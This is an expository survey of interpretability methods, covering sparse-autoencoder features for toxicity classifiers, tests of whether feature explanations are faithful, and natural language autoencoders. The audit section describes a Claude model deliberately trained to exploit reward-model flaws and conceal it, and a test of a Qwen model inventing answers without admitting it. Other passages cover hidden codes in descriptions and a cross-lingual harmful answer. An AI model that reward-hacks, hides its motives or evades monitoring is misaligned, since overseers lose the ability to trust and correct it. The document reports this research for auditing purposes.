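The guarantee may not cover indirect effects. Wu and colleagues point out that deleting an applicant's gender is not enough if the name "Alice" remains, and they intend their penalty to reduce such effects. But a feature for female names can have a direction at right angles to the gender feature. Penalizing one then does not affect the other, so the language model would have to flag both. Similarly, a toxicity classifier blocked from using the names of ethnic groups might use dialect words instead. Swapping group names and dialect words in real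 comments would show whether the classifier still reacts to them.

### A toxicity rule for 13 languages

The simplest classifier built on features has no learned weights. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, released SAEs for seven of the Qwen language models and used two sets of them to detect toxic texts. For each feature j they computed

Δⱼ = P(j is active | toxic) − P(j is active | clean)

where "active" means active on at least one token. They selected up to ten features with the largest Δⱼ in a layer and labelled a text toxic if any of them was active. For each of 13 languages they used 4,000 texts to select features and 1,000 to test the rule, half of them toxic in both cases.

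In English, the F1 score exceeded 0.90 with both models, and adding features beyond the first few improved it little. This may be because, under this rule, a new feature can only add flags, so it has to catch enough new toxic texts to make up for its false alarms. For example, if each feature is wrongly active on 3% of clean texts, independently of the others, two features wrongly flag 5.9% of clean texts and ten flag 26%.

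Features selected on English texts worked fairly well on Russian and French, worse on Arabic and Chinese, and particularly badly on Amharic. The larger model transferred better. When features were selected using only a tenth of the texts, the rule kept about 99% of its performance, so for a language with few labelled examples, the team could select new features instead of reusing the English ones.

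The headline F1 score is the best over all layers on the test texts, which favours the method, although choosing the layer from the selection data gave nearly the same result. A more important reason for caution is that half of the test texts were toxic. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Its F1 score on a balanced test would be 0.90. On Dhara and Sheth's 4,000 news comments, of which 316 were toxic, it would catch 284 toxic comments and wrongly flag 368 clean ones, for an F1 score of 0.59.

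*Qwen-Scope* does not compare its rule with a trained probe. Gallifant and colleagues used the same collection of toxic texts, and their logistic regression reached an F1 score above 0.99 on English. The language models and test texts were different, so this gives only a rough idea of how much performance the rule may lose compared with a probe. A reviewer can trace every flag to a feature, a layer and a token. But because features can only count towards "toxic", the rule cannot take into account that an insult is being quoted.

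### A database of safety features

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a catalogue of features instead of a classifier. It describes 1,758 features of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that relate to pornography, politics, violence or terrorism. To find candidates, they wrote pairs of queries that differed in one concept and looked for features active on only one query in each pair. A user can enter a text and see which of these features each token activates.

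Weng and colleagues had to choose how many units the SAE could use at once, and reconstruction error was a poor guide. With 200 active units, the SAE had 1,160 safety-related features. With 2,000, it had none, even though its error was nearly 50 times smaller. They explain that safety concepts are rare in text, so an SAE with a looser sparsity constraint learns fewer features for them.

The descriptions are rough. Weng and colleagues scored them much as Dugan and colleagues scored theirs, by how well a language model could predict a feature's activations from its description. Descriptions written by the best of three models had an average correlation of 0.33. About 80% of them scored above 0.2, the threshold Weng and colleagues use for interpretability. A moderator should treat the description as a hint and also read the activating text.

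One of their experiments shows how a catalogue of features can be incomplete. They asked the language model about 20 pornographic websites and found three features that were usually active when the model recognized them. The model reliably answered that OnlyFans offers adult content, but all three features were barely active, so a filter based on them would have missed the site.

In another case, the model refused a request involving sexual exploitation in English but answered it harmfully in Hindi, where several of the relevant features were weaker or inactive. Weng and colleagues infer that the model lacks a proper understanding of these concepts in Hindi. The "living room" feature suggests that the model may instead represent them in Hindi through directions that these features don't cover. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational. Changing a few features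 shifted the model's behaviour in the expected direction, but they did not test the whole catalogue.

### What the AI-text detectors add

Dugan and colleagues compared several feature-based detectors of AI-generated text on the same data, and the method would carry over to toxicity. They took the maximum of each feature over the text and trained a logistic regression on the result, once with features of their fine-tuned detector and once with features of the original Gemma. They also tested each version with only the features whose descriptions passed their cut-off of 0.7. These are the F1 scores, in per cent:

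| Classifier | Familiar texts (COLING dev) | New texts (COLING test) | New texts (RAID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Features of the detector, well described only | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Features of the original Gemma, all | 92.6 | 92.2 | 91.8 |
| Features of the original Gemma, well described only | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Counts of stylistic features | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

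For the two rows on the original Gemma, the researchers had continued training the SAEs on texts from the task.

The classifier built on the detector's features scores about the same as the detector on familiar texts and on one of the new sets, where both do badly. We would expect this if the features contained what the detector relies on. But two classifiers can have equal F1 scores and make different mistakes, so the result does not show that the new classifier explains the detector. The detector also does better when false positives must be rare. If each may wrongly flag only 5% of the human texts in RAID, the detector catches 74.9% of the AI texts and the new classifier catches 64.5%.

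The original Gemma's features do much better on the COLING test set, and Dugan and colleagues present this as a strength of feature-based classifiers. But the main comparison doesn't include a linear probe on the original Gemma's raw activations. Fine-tuning may have fitted the detector to peculiarities of its training texts. If so, any simple classifier on the original model might generalise better, with or without an SAE.

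Their filter addresses a weakness in other systems, which give the linear model every feature, including some that have no accurate description. A reviewer can learn nothing from the contribution of such a feature. The filter lowered performance by about one and a half points on familiar texts and by almost nothing on new ones, but the loss was this small only when the SAE suited the texts. With Gemma's public SAEs, used without further training, the filter lowered the share of AI texts caught on the COLING test set from 81.8% to 61.3%, again with 5% of human texts wrongly flagged.

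### What readability costs, and who benefits

On familiar data, making a classifier readable seems to lower its score by anywhere from almost nothing to several percentage points. Dugan and colleagues' best readable version lost 1.2 points of F1 compared with the detector it came from, and the versions built on the original Gemma lost five to nine. For harmful content, the drop may be larger on unfamiliar inputs such as new jailbreaks and other languages, which people also use to evade filters. A feature-based classifier can still beat a fine-tuned one on new data, as one did for AI text.

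A person reviewing a decision can see which features produced it. Suppose a comment quotes someone calling an ethnic group idiots, and a feature-based classifier has a constant of −1.0 and these contributions: insult +2.0, group name +1.2, quotation −0.6. The logit is 1.6 and the probability of "toxic" is 0.83. A reviewer who thinks that naming a group should not count against the author can drop that term, which lowers the logit to 0.4 and the probability to 0.60. The classifier would still flag the comment, so a reviewer who still disagrees has to argue that it gives too little weight to the quotation. With max pooling, each contribution comes from a single token, so the reviewer can also check whether the token that activated the insult feature is really an insult.

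The list is less helpful when the classifier misses harmful content. If a comment contains a veiled threat and no feature represents veiled threats, the list shows a few weak contributions but does not show which feature is missing.

SAE features can help an auditor examine training data without being part of the deployed classifier. Smith and colleagues point out that the SAE doesn't have to belong to the same language model as the classifier, since the audit concerns the data. A moderation team could use a public SAE to look for cues like the academic formatting, correct the dataset, and then train an ordinary probe or fine-tune a model. The team would lose no accuracy, but its reviewers would again see only a score for each comment, without reasons.

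## Testing whether feature explanations are faithful

A moderator reads that a toxicity classifier flagged a comment because of feature F. An SAE found F in the classifier's activations, and a language model labelled it "slur". The explanation combines four claims:

1. Meaning: if F is active, the text contains a slur.
2. Coverage: if the text contains a slur, F is active.
3. Effect: F's activation changed the classifier's output.
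4. Uniqueness: another SAE of equal quality would lead to the same explanation.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. Suppose 400 comments in a dataset contain slurs, and F is active on 100 comments, 95 of which contain one. Then

P(slur | F active) = 95/100 = 0.95

P(F active | slur) = 95/400 ≈ 0.24

The label fits the comments that activate F, but F misses three quarters of the slurs. Someone who reads only the texts that activate F, as users of SAEfarer do, can't notice this. The gap is harmless when explaining a comment that activates F, but it can mislead someone who takes an inactive F as a sign that no slur was involved.

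### Trying to prove a label wrong

A language model usually writes a feature's label after reading the texts that activate the feature most. The basic check tests the label on texts that model has not seen. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In "detection", a second language model reads the label and picks out the texts that contain activating tokens. In "fuzzing", the second model sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Both scores are AUCs.

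The result of testing a feature's label depends heavily on the comparison texts. Suppose the label is "threats", but the feature is active on any statement about what "you will" do or experience. In a set of hostile comments, most such statements are threats. If the comparison texts are recipes and match reports, the label "threats" will separate the two groups well. Testing the feature on "You will love this restaurant" would expose the mistake, because the sentence fits the broader description but not the label. A useful test therefore starts with a rival description and uses texts that fit either it or the label, but not both.

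Automatic labels often seem to fail this kind of scrutiny. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, cite work by Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) that found such labels superficial and oversimplified. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, asked a language model to write new texts that would activate a given feature. The new texts were less likely to activate it when the model was given the automatic description along with the example texts. From reading samples, they believe the descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise.

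### Good labels from an untrained network

Even an accurate label may reveal little about what a network has learned. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of copies with random weights. For the first, they redrew all the weights at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. For the second, they kept the trained token vectors and redrew the rest. The third was the original model before any training. As a negative control, they used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so that tokens no longer had consistent representations.

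They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens, with 32 active features at a time, and used fuzzing to score the labels of 100 random features. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the negative control scored close to 0.5. For the smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. This fits Anthropic's 2023 finding that label scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

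One possible reason is that the text itself already has the structure an SAE looks for. Suppose a token's vector is a sparse mixture of concepts z, combined by a matrix D, plus some noise:

x = Dz + noise

If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

Passing a sparse mixture of concepts through random weights produces another sparse mixture of the same concepts, with different directions. The word "idiot" still has a recognisable vector afterwards, so an SAE can find a feature for it and a language model can label that feature correctly. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence in toy experiments that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

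There are several reasons for not reading too much into the result.

 The clearest comes from Heap and colleagues themselves, who measured how many different tokens activate each feature. If p_t is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the measure is the entropy

H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

which is zero for a feature that is active on only one token. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The SAEs had therefore found different kinds of features in the two cases, and the label scores missed the difference. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that SAEs may well capture something in trained models that random ones lack.

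They also discuss an earlier study of chess-playing networks, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They reply that chess differs from language because a rare word usually goes with a rare concept, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

The control also isn't evidence against the faithfulness of an explanation. A classifier with random weights still produces logits, and if a feature for "idiot" raises its toxic logit, an explanation that reports this is correct. But a good label score doesn't show that the classifier learned the feature in training. An auditor can check this by randomising the classifier's weights, training another SAE and seeing which kinds of features appear only with the trained classifier.

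### Measuring what a feature misses

Tian and colleagues measured coverage without relying on a label. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it.

They sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They could test only 2,061, because the rest were too rare or were often inactive on shortened versions of their own example texts. Most of the tested features had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the texts that should have activated them. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

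A low score could also mean that the language model had written unsuitable texts. Tian and colleagues therefore had people compare new texts with a feature's examples, without knowing where each new text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature, the raters called 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples and only one "unrelated". They called 83% of the texts that did activate the feature "indistinguishable". This is good evidence that the features, rather than the generated texts, caused the low scores, although the sample is small and one of the researchers helped with the rating.

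The 6% may be too low for the SAE as a whole, because the filter removed rare features and probably favoured simple ones. A feature for an uncommon slur or a veiled threat could easily have been left out of the test. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, at 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. It fell with size in all seven kinds of SAE that Tian and colleagues compared. A moderation team that chooses a larger SAE to get more specific features may therefore get less reliable ones.

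### When a specific feature absorbs a general one

Some of these gaps follow from the way SAEs are trained. Let s and k be perpendicular unit vectors in a classifier's activation space, where s represents "slur" and k represents one particular slur. A token with that slur has the activation s + k. An SAE could represent it with two features, each with a value of 1, for a total of 2λ under the usual sparsity penalty. It could also use one feature with the direction (s + k)/√2 and a value of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the single feature. The general "slur" feature is then inactive on this word, although it still activates on other slurs.

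Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption. It arises when one feature implies another, as a particular slur implies "slur". They first showed it on artificial data with four known features, all of which the SAE recovered when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE merged the general direction into the specific feature and stopped using the general feature when the specific one was present.

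They then looked for it in Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words. One feature was active on most tokens beginning with S and identified them with an F1 score of 0.81, but on "short" it was inactive and a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction overlapped only slightly with the direction of a probe for "starts with S" (a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's), but its activation was about five times as high, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the letter. Ablating it strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the overlap with the probe from the feature's direction and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared, which shows that the "short" feature had supplied the information about the letter.

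To count such cases, they looked for words where a probe recognised the first letter but all the main features for that letter were inactive. They counted a word as absorbed if one other feature had by far the largest ablation effect and its direction overlapped with the probe's. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, because it excludes cases where several features share the absorbed information or where the main feature is only weakly active.

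In a toxicity classifier, absorption would change the explanation without changing the total. Suppose the output weights give w·s = 1.0 and w·k = 0.1. These are the contributions to the logit difference for a comment with the slur:

| Feature | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Slur" | 1.0 | 0 |
| The particular word | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Absorption makes the classifier appear to react to this one word rather than to slurs in general. Ablating the "slur" feature doesn't change the comment's score, so an auditor might conclude that the general concept played no part. Similarly, if a team removes a "group name" feature to make a classifier fairer, the bias could remain for any group whose name has absorbed the general direction. To find such cases, the team can run known slurs or group names through the SAE and check which ones leave the general feature inactive.

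### Comparing an ablation with a control

Ablation tests whether a feature affects the output, but removing any large enough vector will change something. In the quoted insult example, the group-name feature had an activation of 3 and contributed 1.2 to the logit difference. If its direction and w both have length 1, ablating it removes a vector of length 3. Removing a random vector of that length in 768 dimensions would typically change the logit difference by 3/√768, or about 0.11. The feature's effect is 11 times as large, so the length of the removed vector alone doesn't explain the effect.

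Random directions are a weak baseline, as Lee and Heimersheim found for SAE errors. A stricter baseline is to remove another feature that is active on the same text, scaled so that both removed vectors have the same length.

Liu and Deng ran a test of this kind on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the models' weights instead of the texts that activate a feature. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the model's output weights shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. Multiplying its encoder direction by the token vectors shows which input tokens activate it. They call a feature "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens are spelled alike and have similar vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the features in the Gemma models qualified by the output measure, though this share depends on the thresholds they chose.

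They then ablated 100 semantic features per layer, each on the text that activated it most, and recorded the change in the logit of the feature's top token. For comparison, they ablated a non-semantic feature of matched norm that was active at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison features.

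This confirms that the weights predict which output a feature influences. But the test measured each pair on the token that the semantic feature was expected to affect, and there was no particular reason to expect the other feature to affect it. In a toxicity classifier, both features would have to be compared on the same logit difference. Matching the norms of the decoder directions may also not be enough, because the length of the removed vector depends on the feature's activation as well, and each semantic feature was tested where its activation was highest.

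The weight-based account also covers features that no label describes well. In a transformer, attention determines which other tokens each token takes information from. Liu and Deng used the weights of the next attention layer to find features that should strongly influence attention. Ablating these features changed later tokens' attention to the feature's position 9 to 37 times as much as ablating matched features did, and changed that position's own attention 43 to 2,161 times as much (all figures are medians). For example, a toxicity classifier might have a feature that makes the special token attend to the word "not". That feature could determine the label of "not an idiot" even if a moderator who saw it in a list would not recognise a meaning in it.

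### Necessary and sufficient features

Ablation asks whether features are necessary. One can also ask whether they are sufficient, by keeping them and setting all the others to their average values. For a set of features S, with g for the layers that follow and h̄ and f̄ⱼ for average values, the two tests compute

necessity = g(h) − g(h − Σ_{j∈S} fⱼdⱼ)

sufficiency = g(h) − g(h̄ + Σ_{j∈S} (fⱼ − f̄ⱼ)dⱼ)

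For a comment labelled toxic, a large first value means the classifier's decision depended on the features, and a second value near zero means those features alone were enough to produce it. These values correspond to the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores that Mathew and colleagues computed by deleting words.

The answers can differ. In the earlier example with two interchangeable insult features, either one is sufficient and neither is necessary. Now suppose that the classifier objects only to an insult aimed at a group:

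g = 3 · min(f_insult, f_group) − 1

If both features have a value of 1, the logit difference is 2, and removing either lowers it to −1, so each is necessary but not sufficient. The explanation "because of the insult" would therefore pass an ablation test even though it omits the other necessary feature.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, designed tests of necessity and sufficiency for SAE reconstructions. Their task required a language model to complete a sentence with the right name. Because the information relevant to this task is known, they could build supervised features as a standard for judging the SAEs. A toxicity classifier has no such standard, since nobody knows in advance which concepts it uses.

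### How ablation can mislead

Removing a feature can produce an activation that no real text would produce. Suppose a classifier has one feature t for "the topic is a religion" and another n for "names a religion", and that in real comments the two always have the same value. The later layers compute

g = 1 + 4 · ReLU(t − n)

For every real comment, t − n is zero and the logit difference is 1. If both features are 1, rewriting the comment without the religion would set both to 0 and leave the logit difference at 1. Ablating only n makes t − n equal to 1, which never happens on real comments, and raises the logit difference to 5. The ablation therefore wrongly suggests that naming a religion counts strongly against "toxic".

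Ablation can also miss a real effect because another part of the network compensates. Let f be an insult feature and u a copy of the same information at another token, and suppose that the later layers compute

g = 2f + 2 · ReLU(u − f) − 1

When a comment contains an insult, f and u are both 1, the second term is zero, and the logit difference of 1 is due entirely to f. Ablating f raises the second term to 2, so the logit difference stays at 1. Deleting the insult from the comment would lower the logit difference to −1.

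The choice of layer matters for a similar reason. Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention had moved the information about the first letter from the original word to the final token, so ablating features at the original word had little effect. Ablating an insult feature at the word "idiot" in a late layer of a BERT-style classifier could also have little effect, even if the classifier had used information from that word.

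Replacing a feature's value with one from a similar real comment, rather than with zero, makes impossible combinations of feature values less likely. Ablating the feature at several tokens and layers at once can reveal whether the classifier compensates for its removal. Editing the comment itself avoids both problems, but it tests the effect of the words, not of the feature. If editing the comment and changing the feature give conflicting results, the explanation is incomplete or wrong.

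### Would another autoencoder agree?

An SAE's training starts from random weights, so the simplest way to test whether its features are unique is to retrain it from different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) state their finding in their title, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites their paper among several that found SAEs highly sensitive to their starting weights and settings. A feature that appears in only one run can still accurately describe something in the activations, but an explanation that names it depends partly on chance.

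Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAEs do not find one correct list of features, partly because a feature can be a combination of simpler ones. Chanin and colleagues cite related work in which an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE split a feature for "Einstein" into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". An explanation may therefore name "Einstein" or the three parts, depending on the SAE.

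The usual quality scores don't help to choose. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs that behave similarly need not have reproducible features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* makes the point more drastically with SAEs whose parts are partly random. In one version, the decoder directions stay fixed at random values throughout training. In another, the encoder does. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and 500 million tokens of training text:

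| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted editing of the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Training can still change the soft-frozen version substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of about 0.6 with any other direction that training favours, which is a very strong resemblance in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The encoder is also free to learn when each feature should be active, so this version's good scores may reflect real learning. But the comparison shows that SAEs with quite different directions can score almost equally well, so a high score is no reason to prefer one SAE's explanation to another's.

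Different SAEs can divide the same concept into different features, so an auditor can compare concepts instead of single features. Suppose one SAE attributes 1.2 of a comment's logit difference to "group name", and a second attributes 0.7 to "religion" and 0.5 to "nationality". Both attribute 1.2 in total to the mention of a group. If a third SAE attributes only 0.3 to such features and leaves the rest in its error term, there is less reason to trust the explanation. Agreement between SAEs doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful, because SAEs trained on the same texts can miss the same features.

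### Discovering a pattern and confirming it

Peng and colleagues accept much of the criticism but argue that critics have focused on the wrong use of SAEs. They think SAEs do poorly when the user already knows the concept, as in detecting harmful requests, and are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. Once an SAE has suggested a concept, people or a language model can label the texts for it directly. The researcher then tests the hypothesis with these labels and no longer needs the feature.

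One study searched news headlines for concepts that predict reader engagement. Its method, based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting of a language model, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Another study applied SAEs to data on people's choices between chatbot answers and found that people often preferred toxic answers.

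This procedure avoids most of the problems above. If a feature misses half of the relevant comments, direct labelling finds the rest. If another SAE would have suggested a different concept, the researcher can test that one as well. Chance findings are still a risk. With 6,144 features and a 5% significance threshold, about 307 would appear to predict a classifier's errors even if none did, so the confirmation has to use new comments. Labelling also confirms only a correlation, so the researcher still has to change the concept in the text and measure the logit.

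It is less clear whether SAEs are the best source of hypotheses. In an online discussion of Smith and colleagues' negative results, Marks, whose team removed gender features from the profession classifier, mentions that ordinary semantic search did well in an auditing exercise where SAEs had at first looked impressive. Another participant points out that methods without access to a model's internals may work as well as SAEs and need no expensive training beforehand.

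Marks also disagrees with Peng and colleagues' emphasis on discovering unexpected problems, which he thinks accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. He sees more value in controlling a known concept when no data isolate it, as in the profession classifier. But he concedes that deleting gendered words also works well on that task, which makes the task weaker evidence for the method. Another participant doubts that such data would often be lacking if people made a serious effort to create them. The doubt seems justified for group names in comments, since anyone can swap them. Pairs of comments that differ only in sarcasm are harder to write, so a sarcasm feature might be more useful.

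For a moderation team, the safest use of an SAE is to suggest what to test. If a feature is active on many wrongly flagged comments, the team has good reason to edit some of those comments and run the classifier again. An ablation can support an explanation of a single decision if it has a larger effect than a matched control and the result agrees with the effect of editing the text. An inactive "slur" feature does not show that a comment contains no slur or that the classifier did not use one.

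## Explanations in words, checked by reconstruction

The code of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a passage of ordinary English, so it does not need naming afterwards, as the features of an SAE do. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic for large language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model turns an activation into text, a second rebuilds the activation from that text alone, and training lowers the reconstruction error. Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the text is true.

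### From activation to text and back

The verbalizer is a copy of the language model under study. It receives a prompt asking for a description of a vector, with the activation h inserted where one token's vector would normally go, and writes four or five short passages z. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads z and outputs the reconstruction ĥ. With every activation scaled to length 1, training minimises the average of

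L = ‖h − ĥ‖², where z = verbalizer(h) and ĥ = reconstructor(z)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE).

Exact copies of the language model are a poor starting point, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise each one, focusing on what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This "warm start" gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

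The two models then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer outputs discrete words, which creates the same gradient problem that Pfeiffer and colleagues had with film reviews, so its training uses reinforcement learning. This makes descriptions with a low reconstruction error more likely.

The loss does not require z to be readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though the FVE rose. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a KL penalty as well as the warm start. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain that the penalty measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from their values after the warm start.

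The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Training takes a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### Use in audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help uncover a hidden motive. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent, itself a language model, had to find out why the trained model did odd things, such as putting chocolate in recipes.

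*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

It is less clear whether the descriptions came from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented documents, and its descriptions might have mentioned them regardless of the activation. But descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, which suggests that the activation mattered.

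In five other tests, the researchers knew what information an activation should contain and checked whether the description included it. Scores rose during training, but sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the text from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly as informative after the warm start (83%) as at the end of training (86%).

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test closer to lie detection. A Qwen model has to look up a fact with a broken tool, and the researchers keep the cases where it invents an answer without admitting it. A language model then judges whether phrases in the NLA's text, such as "mock license records", suggest that Qwen knew the answer was false. The results varied so much between random seeds that the researchers did not use the test to compare NLA designs.

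### False details

The NLA for Opus 4.6 described a text about Korean historical records as referring to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this kind of error was typical. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the topic. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding by other means.

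They report a "substantial" rate of false claims that stayed roughly flat during training, so better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more accurate. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reports that 75% of the claims in randomly sampled descriptions were false. Choosing whichever of five descriptions a separate judge rated most truthful lowered the share only to 69%. Dingeto studied a public NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model than Opus, so the rate for Claude may differ.

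A moderator could check a claim like "the comment quotes a politician" by reading the comment. A claim like "the classifier treats the quotation as the author's own opinion" would explain a decision, but it is much harder to check.

### A false description that decodes perfectly

Suppose a toxicity classifier's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the comment contains an insult and the second is 1 if it names an ethnic group. All the comments are about politics. A verbalizer and a reconstructor could settle on this code:

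| Comment | Activation | Description | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult and group name | (1, 1) | "Praises a recipe" | (1, 1) |
| Insult only | (1, 0) | "Praises a film" | (1, 0) |
| Group name only | (0, 1) | "Criticises a recipe" | (0, 1) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | "Criticises a film" | (0, 0) |

The reconstruction error is zero and the FVE is 1, yet every description is false. Reconstruction only requires that the descriptions always use "praises" for insults and "recipe" for group names.

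The same trick works for any NLA. Let π be a rule that replaces each text with a different one, so that no two texts get the same replacement. If the verbalizer writes π(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor reverses the rule before reading, then

reconstructor(π⁻¹(π(z))) = reconstructor(z) = ĥ

The error is the same for every activation, so reconstruction error alone cannot distinguish true descriptions from false ones. A low error does show that the text contains enough information to tell activations apart, at least for a reader who knows the code.

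A description can also be partly true. Šekrst and Geld imagine an activation that occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Its description lists these words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list. If so, deleting the explanation, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the reconstruction. They conclude that reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to identify an activation, not whether it correctly describes what the activation does.

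Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the topic also raised it more than deleting unrelated false ones, and both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect this if the reconstructor responds to closeness in topic, since true claims are usually the closest. Their reading also fits the flat rate of false claims. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's reasoning.

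### How much the ordinary meaning of words helps

A real NLA is unlikely to describe insults as praise, because of the warm start and the KL penalty. Suppose that after the warm start, when the activation contains an insult, the verbalizer writes "insults" with probability 0.9 and "praises" with probability 0.1. The KL penalty for always writing a word that had probability p is −ln p, which is about 0.1 for "insults" and 2.3 for "praises". Swapping the words does not improve the reconstruction, so training favors "insults", which has the lower penalty.

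The protection is weaker for details that the activation does not contain. Suppose the activation encodes that a comment names a politician but not which one, and the verbalizer gives eight names a probability of 1/8 each. Settling on any one of them incurs a penalty of ln 8, or about 2.1, whether or not the name is correct. The two models could then use the eight names to encode eight degrees of hostility, if the gain in reconstruction outweighed the penalty. The description would read like normal English but usually name the wrong politician. The warm start probably encourages such guessing, because Claude wrote the summaries for it from the full text, which may include details that the activation lacks.

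Rewording the descriptions is one way to look for hidden codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found similar results with a public NLA based on Qwen2.5-7B. This is good evidence that the NLAs do not hide information in unusual phrasing or word order. It does not rule out the politician code, because a paraphrase or translation would keep the politician's name.

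Denamganaï also tested how well the reconstructor distinguishes between descriptions. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into an activation, and the candidate whose activation was closest to the original won. The NLA's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions of itself with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing given the standard error of 6.7 points.

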